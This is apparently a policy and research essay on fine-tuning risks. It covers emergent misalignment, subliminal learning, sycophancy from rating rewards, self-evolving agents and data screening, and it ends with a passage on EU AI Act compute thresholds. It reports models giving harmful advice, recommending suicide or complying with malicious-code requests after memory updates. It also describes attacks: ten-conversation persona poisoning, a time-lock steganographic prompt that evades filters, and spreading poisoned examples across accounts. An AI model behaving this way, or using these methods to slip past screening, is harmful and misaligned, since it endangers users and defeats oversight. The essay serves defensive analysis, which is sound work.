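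In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on bad advice misaligns a model even more effectively than training on bad code. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which a user may miss in a quick read of the data, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. In mixed datasets, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

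It is less clear how often this would happen with human-written data. Wang and colleagues also trained on ordinary human-written datasets and saw broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained models on human-written web documents full of villains and domination. The documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. A company that fine-tunes on old customer emails therefore has less reason to worry than one that has a model write its training examples.

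Many models resist the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they trained on insecure code showed it in both of their training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the new skill. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill, but a user who didn't know about the problem would have no reason to stop then.

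Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in a behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that deceived in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards would score (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on the same questions with good answers scored near zero.

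The two newest models changed least, but part of the reason may be technical. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapter reached fewer of its parts than in the other models. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since its results on capability tests also fell by almost seven points. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between susceptibility and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they did not test the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects.

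### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains, because it has to continue novels, forum posts and news reports. Villains give bad advice, so the easiest way for fine-tuning to make bad advice more likely may be to make the model act more like a villain in every context. The model would then show the villain's other habits too.

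Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. As a network processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. They broke these lists into recurring patterns and compared how active each pattern was before and after training on bad data. One pattern that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o's activations made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the bad behaviour.

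Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the harmful training starts. In an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion weights, Nadaf found the activation patterns that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one saying the same words. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random patterns had no effect. Adding them to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could teach that behaviour without causing the misalignment.

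*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a related proposal, that training makes a model behave badly in general because a broad change is easier to find than one confined to a single subject. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, since supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods. If the explanation based on characters is right, the sort of speaker who would have written a training example matters more than its subject, and few data-screening rules would check for that.

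### Repairs that hide the problem

A user who notices the misalignment can apparently fix it with little training, though later work makes this less certain. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost vanished. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. They at first saw an equally quick recovery, which seemed to protect the model against further bad training, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

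Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment can persist in situations that ordinary tests don't cover. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, models previously trained on insecure code could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when asked to format their replies like code.

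GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset still gave misaligned answers when the test question also mentioned an educational purpose. Another method, which Anthropic has used in its own training, adds a statement to the training prompt that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. This usually prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but wording similar to the added statement could bring it back.

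Real datasets are mostly good, with some bad material mixed in. Training on such a mixture is likely to produce a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts, so an unsuspecting user who tests it with general questions will conclude that it is fine.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

In the cases so far, someone reading the data closely might have found a flaw in the code or a mistake in the advice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which the data carry a trait with no visible sign of it for a reader to find.

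In the experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

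Other researchers have passed on less innocent traits in this way, including hidden triggers and even a simple capability, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, for preferences such as a favourite colour, students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's instead of the exact one.

The effect appears most consistently when the teacher and the student come from the same original model. An invented model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on a + b, while its preference for cats depends on b alone. Somebody raises the teacher's b by 1, which strengthens its preference for cats and shifts its numbers by 1. A student with the original weights then trains to copy those numbers. To match them, its a + b must rise by 1, and because both weights affect the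 numbers equally, training raises each by a half. The rise in b gives the student half of the teacher's added preference for cats, even though it trained only on numbers.

The theorem behind subliminal learning generalises this. Let the shared starting weights be θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change. Let J be the table of how strongly each weight affects each output on the unrelated prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To check whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two:

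δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly towards it whenever that change affects the outputs. The argument holds only if both models have the same J, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives from their identical starting weights. In a model with different starting weights, other weights produce the numbers, so the model can copy the teacher's numbers without acquiring its trait.

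The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep pointing the same way once the teacher has moved far from the start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked this in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The pull towards the teacher's trait was weak, but it lasted throughout training and helped the student acquire the trait.

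In language models the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the model received before each conversation. One student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% with the instructions used in training and in 12.9% without them. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

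The effect can still occur in practice despite this fragility. Adapters are the usual way to fine-tune cheaply, and companies normally use the same standing instructions throughout a product. Cloud's team also obtained the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. A company meets the main condition if it uses one customised version of a model to write training examples for another, which is not unusual. The teacher doesn't have to write the examples, either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing data by how well they agree with a teacher that has the trait.

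### Rewards that taught the wrong lesson

Large developers make similar mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the release tests measured flattery specifically.

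Each thumbs-up was harmless by itself. It recorded a satisfied user, and a company reasonably wants more of those. But people are somewhat more likely to approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings taken together favored answers that agreed with the user.

The mentions of goblins that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite from OpenAI's report are a milder case. Presumably, answers that mentioned goblins tended to score well on the "Nerdy" reward. These mentions were harmless, but a reward for confident answers could encourage invented facts in the same way, and users would find those harder to notice.

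Wang and colleagues report a more serious example from OpenAI. The company used a version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, for internal testing. The researchers found that it sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. They think this tendency was probably a side effect of training the model to be helpful at all costs. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human-written data made the tendency stronger.

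### Agents that learn from their own work

A system that generates its own lessons may learn from data that no person chose. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that improve themselves by retraining their weights, storing memories, making tools or rearranging their working procedures. They found that all four methods could make the agents less safe.

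Retraining gradually made two models worse. One invented programming problems for itself and learned by solving them. Its answers to harmful requests became less safe as training went on, even though the problems contained no explicitly harmful content. The other, an agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

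Memory made a coding agent much more likely to comply with harmful requests, without any change to its weights. The researchers had the agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of real software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for malicious code while it had access to these notes. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes were about fixing software, and the agent's developer would have had no obvious reason to remove them.

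The clearest example is a customer-service agent that remembered how customers had rated its decisions. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds of simulated conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions rose abruptly. Each record in its memory was accurate, but the agent drew a bad conclusion because the ratings measured how pleased customers were, not what the refunds cost the company.

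Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they wrote the memories themselves, for 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the company. One model recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the memories, none of the models did anything unsafe. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. Because the researchers designed the memories to be misleading, these rates show how strongly past ratings can influence a model but provide little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

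The other two methods caused trouble because precautions were missing. An agent given a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive of files, might write a small tool for it and later reuse the tool on a file from an untrusted source. Across eight leading models, agents handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of tests on average, sometimes because the tool was flawed and sometimes because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In the test of working procedures, an automatic search for better coding results selected a sensible way to write software, which was to produce three solutions and combine them into one answer. But when the request was for malicious code, this procedure tended to favour the most complete solution, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

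The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may judge their own memories better. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point to a problem that better judgement might not remove, which is that a system's actions affect what it experiences next. An agent that gives generous refunds will attract customers who want refunds, and their ratings will reinforce that behaviour. Two copies of the same agent can therefore come to behave differently depending on which customers they meet, which makes drift hard to measure before release.

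### Material that somebody else planted

Users seldom write all their own training data. They download it, buy it or collect it from customers and websites, and any of these sources may contain examples planted to change the models trained on them. A small number of planted documents can be enough. Wang and colleagues needed at least 25% bad data in their own experiments, but they note that earlier research on such attacks succeeded with much smaller shares. They also warn that incorrect examples that look harmless may get past filters for malicious data.

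Qi and colleagues showed that training examples can make a model harmful without containing harmful content. They wrote ten short conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an obedient assistant and carries out harmless requests. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on these ten raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3% when users addressed it by its new name. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged any of the conversations. An attentive person might find them odd, but few people read every entry in a dataset of thousands.

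The people in these cases could not have predicted the harm from their data or their purpose. Some of the data had visible faults. A security engineer, for example, could have found the flaws in the insecure code and predicted that a model trained on it would write insecure code, but would hardly have expected the model to praise Nazis. The number sequences, the satisfied ratings and the notes on fixing software had no faults to find. The users wanted a maths tutor, a cheaper copy of a model or happier customers, and none of these purposes suggested harm. Under a rule that required users to say what they were training on and why, all of them could have answered truthfully and still had their training approved.

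## Can the line be drawn by screening what a model learns from?

A company that hosts a model can inspect a customer's training data before training starts and refuse the job if it finds a problem. A rule enforced at this point could prevent a dangerous change to the model. But the company would have to tell dangerous data from harmless data, and some dangerous data look entirely ordinary.

### What providers check

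Microsoft's March 2025 documentation for its Azure cloud service describes two automatic checks that run when customers train a model. The first screens the training data. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the training job fails and the customer gets a message naming the kinds of harm, such as hate or violence. The second tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

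OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar test of the finished model in 13 categories, including harassment, propaganda, self-harm and illicit advice. If too many of the model's answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. No category covers deception or flattery, so a model that had learned either could pass.

The guide lists no check on who the customer is or what the model is for. OpenAI now restricts fine-tuning by customer, but only because it is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it in July. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Some will presumably move to open-weight models, where no provider screens the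 data.

Identity checks would help a provider ban someone who had already misused its service, but they would do little about an honest customer with a harmful dataset. Catching that case depends largely on checking the data.

### What content filters catch

*Knowingly Wrong* measured how well training data is screened by two filters, the classifier Llama Guard 4 and a GPT-4o model instructed to score harm. The table gives the percentage of examples each filter flagged, out of 400 examples per dataset.

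| Training data | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 75.8 | 95.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Good medical advice | 18.3 | 0 |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8 | 0 |
| False facts (most-flagged dataset) | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Llama Guard has a category for specialised advice and seems to flag examples because of their topic. If a bank trained a model on prudent advice, Llama Guard would flag nearly half the examples. GPT-4o avoided these false alarms, but both filters passed almost all the false claims, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union in 2016.

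The false facts contained nothing harmful, yet training on them could still cause emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. The researchers had a model write two sets of answers for each of 12 false facts. For one set, they told it to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training. Models trained on either set repeated the falsehood, but the first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Measurements of the models' activations suggest a reason: misalignment was worse when a model still represented the true fact internally while stating the false one.

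A simple word-counting program told the two sets apart 89.3% of the time, but only 59.6% of the time on a fact it had not seen before, which is not much better than a coin toss. The program had learned the wording used for particular facts, so it would not help a provider decide which new dataset to refuse.

### Finding harmless examples that weaken refusals

Other screens use the model's own activations. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins by using them to study why benign fine-tuning weakens safety. It identifies two directions in the activations of Llama-3-8B, one separating harmless requests from harmful ones and the other separating compliance with harmful requests from refusal. In the middle layers the two directions were almost at right angles, which suggests that recognising harm and agreeing to help are separate processes in the model.

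After benign fine-tuning, the model's response to harmful requests moved a long way towards compliance and only slightly along the other direction. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate clusters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can still tell them apart but complies more often. The clusters show that the information distinguishing the two kinds of request is still present, but not how much it influences the answer.

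DataShield scores each training example by how far it would push the model towards compliance. It begins with 100 harmful requests, each paired with one answer that complies and one that refuses. If h(x, y) is the average activation at a given layer over the words of answer y to request x, the compliance direction at that layer is

v = average of h(x, complying answer) − average of h(x, refusal)

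The method then selects the layer that best separates the two kinds of answer. For each layer it calculates

vᵀBv / vᵀ(B + W)v

where B measures the spread between the two groups of answers and W the spread within each group. A value near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart. After scaling v to length 1 at the chosen layer, DataShield gives each training example the score

s = (h(x, y′) − h(x, y)) · v

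where y′ is the answer in the training data and y is the answer the original model would have given. If activations had only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8), a model answer at (1, 1) would measure 1.4 along v and a training answer at (2, 3) would measure 3.6, for a score of 2.2. To avoid generating an answer to every request, the program estimates the model's position from the last word fragment of the request. It can rank 10,000 examples in half an hour on one graphics processor.

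The ranking works well at the extremes. Llama-3-8B originally gave harmful answers to 12.75% of a set of harmful requests. Training it on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from the Dolly dataset raised this to 91%, while training it on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples reduced it to 2%. When Llama Guard did the ranking, training on even the 1,000 examples it ranked safest raised the rate to 66.75%.

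A provider would more likely remove the worst examples and train on the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removing the worst 20%. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to the same requests.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Trained on all data | Trained after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
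| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 51.25 |

Filtering helped in all six cases, but in five of them the model remained far less safe than before training. Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. Such a rate is hard to define here because the filter always removes 2,000 of every 10,000 examples, even from a dataset that would do no damage.

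The high-scoring examples tended to be long answers to open-ended questions. A lyrical answer about parenting ranked among the riskiest, and a one-line reply that cats do not have wings ranked among the safest. A rule based on this score would restrict a company that builds a tutor much more than one that sorts invoices.

### Scoring data by the trait they teach

DataShield measures a single tendency. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had already developed a more general method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To build a vector for a trait such as "evil", they have a model answer questions both in an evil way and in a helpful way, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score for a training example as

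v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here y is the training answer, y′ is the model's own answer, and a is the activation for each. The calculation is the same as DataShield's except that v is a different direction. The two papers swap the meanings of y and y′. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on text the model would have written anyway changes the model little.

Kowal and colleagues tested the score on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. They ranked the examples by score, removed the worst and retrained the model. The score worked well when the flawed data resembled the trait, as bad medical advice resembles evil, but was less reliable for mistakes in school maths. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with about 19 minutes for influence functions, an older method that estimates how each example would change the weights.

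A version of the method that needs less computation leaves out the model's own answer. This version was used to pick out the safest 5% of a dataset of real conversations written by people. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and it scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports error rates for a related use of the evil vector, monitoring a model as it trains. This detector flagged 25.5% of harmless cases and missed 3.7% of misaligned ones. Other settings cut false alarms to 8.4% but missed at least about 15% of misaligned cases. The paper's own monitor, which tracks seven measurements, flagged 2.0% of harmless cases and missed 1.8% of misaligned ones.

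Suppose a provider runs 1,000 training jobs, of which ten would misalign the model. At these rates, the evil vector would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 250 harmless jobs. The seven-part monitor would catch about as many and flag 20 harmless ones. Neither method can flag a job until training is under way.

It is harder to set a legal limit on scores calculated before training. *Knowingly Wrong* compared datasets of wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. Within each subject, answers that were more wrong generally scored higher for dishonesty. But across all four subjects, the dishonesty score had almost no correlation with how misaligned the trained model became (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). A cut-off that worked for cooking would therefore fail for sport. Persona vectors also gave similar scores to the two sets of false facts, although training on them had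 different effects. They detected that the data were false but not how much harm the data would do, and they can only measure traits chosen in advance.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict the harm more directly. An AI system reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A statistical formula combines those ratings with how often each kind of failure occurs and how prone the model already is to it. When given one case that turned out badly and one that didn't, the method ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Leading models predicting without this help were right between 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

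The method also found problem examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had passed. Removing them reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in simulated conversations was too small to be sure of. The predictions were right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which half the cases turned out badly. That could help a provider choose which jobs to examine closely, but if the provider refused a job on this basis, the customer would have good grounds to complain.

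### A mathematical limit on filters

Better filters may not solve the problem completely. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt. They assume that the filter cannot use the model's weights and runs much faster than the model, since a filter with equal computing power could replace the model. They also assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but take a long, predictable time to solve.

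The puzzle's writer chooses two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times and finds the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q is believed to need all t squarings, one after another, however many computers they have. Squaring t times raises r to the power 2ᵗ, and the writer can take a shortcut by replacing that exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The shortcut reduces the exponent from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 4, and 2⁴ is also 16.

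An attacker can use the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. The attacker then has a program write an innocent-looking prompt, using those bits to make each choice it would normally make at random, such as which of two equally likely words comes next. A specially built model can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

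Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but say that cryptographic flaws that once looked artificial later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum network in 2016.

The proof covers prompts, and a companion result covers outputs, but neither covers training data. The proof's assumptions also fit training data poorly, because a provider can spend hours on a dataset, knows the model's weights and can run the model itself. Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate its examples, and nothing in the proof shows that the model would decode a message hidden in their wording. Subliminal learning can pass on a trait through meaningless data, but for a different reason.

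The result applies more directly to stored memory, because a saved note becomes part of a later prompt. The result gives lawmakers a reason not to accept a fast, separate filter as a guarantee of safety. The proof does not cover screens that use the model's weights, such as DataShield.

### When the data arrive a little at a time

All these screens work best on a complete dataset, but a system that learns in use gets its data one interaction at a time. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that a malicious user could avoid detection by feeding it bad examples one by one.

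Screening is difficult partly because harmful examples can look much like harmless ones. If harmful examples score 0.1 higher on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, a single score is almost no help in telling whether an example is harmful. The average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the same difference is ten times the error and easy to detect. A provider could add up an account's scores over several months, but an attacker could spread the examples across many accounts.

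Scores like DataShield's have a further weakness here, because they compare each example with the model's answer. Once some examples have made the model's answers more compliant, later examples score lower than they would have at the start. A long series of examples could each pass the screen and still change the model a great deal. To detect this, the provider would have to keep the original model and compare every new example with its answers.

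Screening each item may fail even when the filter works as intended. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), student models wrote answers and learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on them. An AI judge removed 15% to 20% of the answers as incoherent or misaligned before they could affect the weights. After three rounds of training, the student based on Llama gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it. The harm apparently came through the teacher's guidance on answers that looked acceptable.

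Screening looks more promising if the system stores what it learns as text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a filter could then read both what users showed the system and what it kept. An agent might process a thousand emails and save three sentences, which a reviewer could read and delete if necessary. For systems that learn by changing their weights, the essay suggests blocking updates from suspicious exchanges and adding a little training in good character before each daily release.

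However, a reviewer who can read a note may still not foresee its effect. Notes about fixing software made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a filter for harmful content would probably have passed those notes.

### Rules about where the data came from

The law already restricts what models may learn from, but mainly based on how a company obtained the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos.

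A year later, the FTC and the Justice Department settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The agencies alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

Rules of this kind are easier to enforce than rules about effects. A regulator can establish from a company's records whether users consented, and doesn't have to prove what a model learned or whether it is dangerous. Deleting the whole model also avoids the difficulty of removing one group's data from weights shaped by all the training data.

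Lawful data can produce a dangerous model. A face-recognition system trained with everyone's consent would be as useful to a stalker as one trained without it, and a model can lawfully learn about viruses from a published virology paper. But a model trained on pirated cookbooks may infringe copyright without being dangerous.

Whether another model wrote the data is one fact about its source that does affect safety. Subliminal learning works best between models with the same origin, so a rule could require customers to disclose which model generated their examples. Such a rule would not have stopped Qi and colleagues, who wrote their ten obedient-assistant conversations themselves and had every right to use them.

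## Can the amount of training mark the line?

A regulator who cannot reliably tell dangerous training data from harmless data could instead base rules on the amount of training. Developers already measure this as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Checking a number is easier than judging what a model will learn from a dataset, and lawmakers in Europe and California have written compute into their rules. However, a dangerous change to a model may need very little compute.

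### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The Act says that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

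Developers often keep that original figure secret. If the modifier doesn't know it and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

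The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. Someone who modifies a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and knows that figure, can use up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP before becoming a provider. Someone who doesn't know it becomes one at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth as much.

Crossing the threshold doesn't make a modification illegal, but the new provider has to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, test the new version, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack. The Act's separate test for AI systems in high-risk uses, "substantial modification", does not depend on compute.

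The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would meet the criterion at the time. Cursor's Composer 2 appears to meet it. If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, as Cursor's vice president said, Cursor's own training used about three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold.

An earlier draft would have applied to more companies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes this draft, which the EU's AI Office published in April 2025. The draft set fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10²⁴ for those with systemic risk. If an original provider's own later training passed the lower threshold, the draft treated the result as a distinct model. The final guidelines dropped that rule. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, anything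 the original provider does after the main training run belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

A provider whose model learned from its users every day could therefore train it for years without crossing this threshold. The provider would still have to keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model may also fall outside the rule. The Commission decides case by case who has modified such a model, and says that an important factor may be control of the weights, which the provider of a hosted model has.

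The rule seems not to have changed since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same 10²³ threshold. It gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, dates them July 18, 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

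There is more pressure to change the 10²⁵ figure. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, but the Commission had not committed to a change. One of the fallbacks is a third of this figure, so raising the figure would also let people modify the most advanced models more heavily before becoming providers.

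### Calculating the compute

For a typical large language model, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights. A model with P weights that trains on D tokens therefore uses about

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens. This would be enough text for 6,000 examples, the number in the insecure-code dataset that misaligned GPT-4o, even if each ran to more than 1,600 tokens. The compute is

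6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A third of 10²⁵ is about 800,000 times as much, and even a third of 10²³ is nearly 8,000 times as much.

The guidelines also allow a calculation from hardware, which multiplies the number of processors by the time they are in use, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 processor (989 trillion operations a second, at 50% of peak), the company's run would take about 2.4 processor-hours, while reaching a third of 10²⁵ operations would take 1.9 million processor-hours.

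The formula makes it easier to see what the one-third rule measures. When a modifier trains all the weights, P is the same for both runs and cancels out:

6PD(modification) / 6PD(original) = D(modification) / D(original)

So a modifier effectively crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. This is a good reason for the threshold to rise with P, but it also rises with D. Two of the guidelines' sample models have 1.54 billion and 1.7 billion weights, and were trained on 18 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. A modifier could train the first on 6 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold and the second on 12 trillion, though the same modification would take nearly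 the same amount of compute on both.

The threshold is very high for the most heavily trained models. Someone who modifies a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can add 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider, which is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a whole model has systemic risk.

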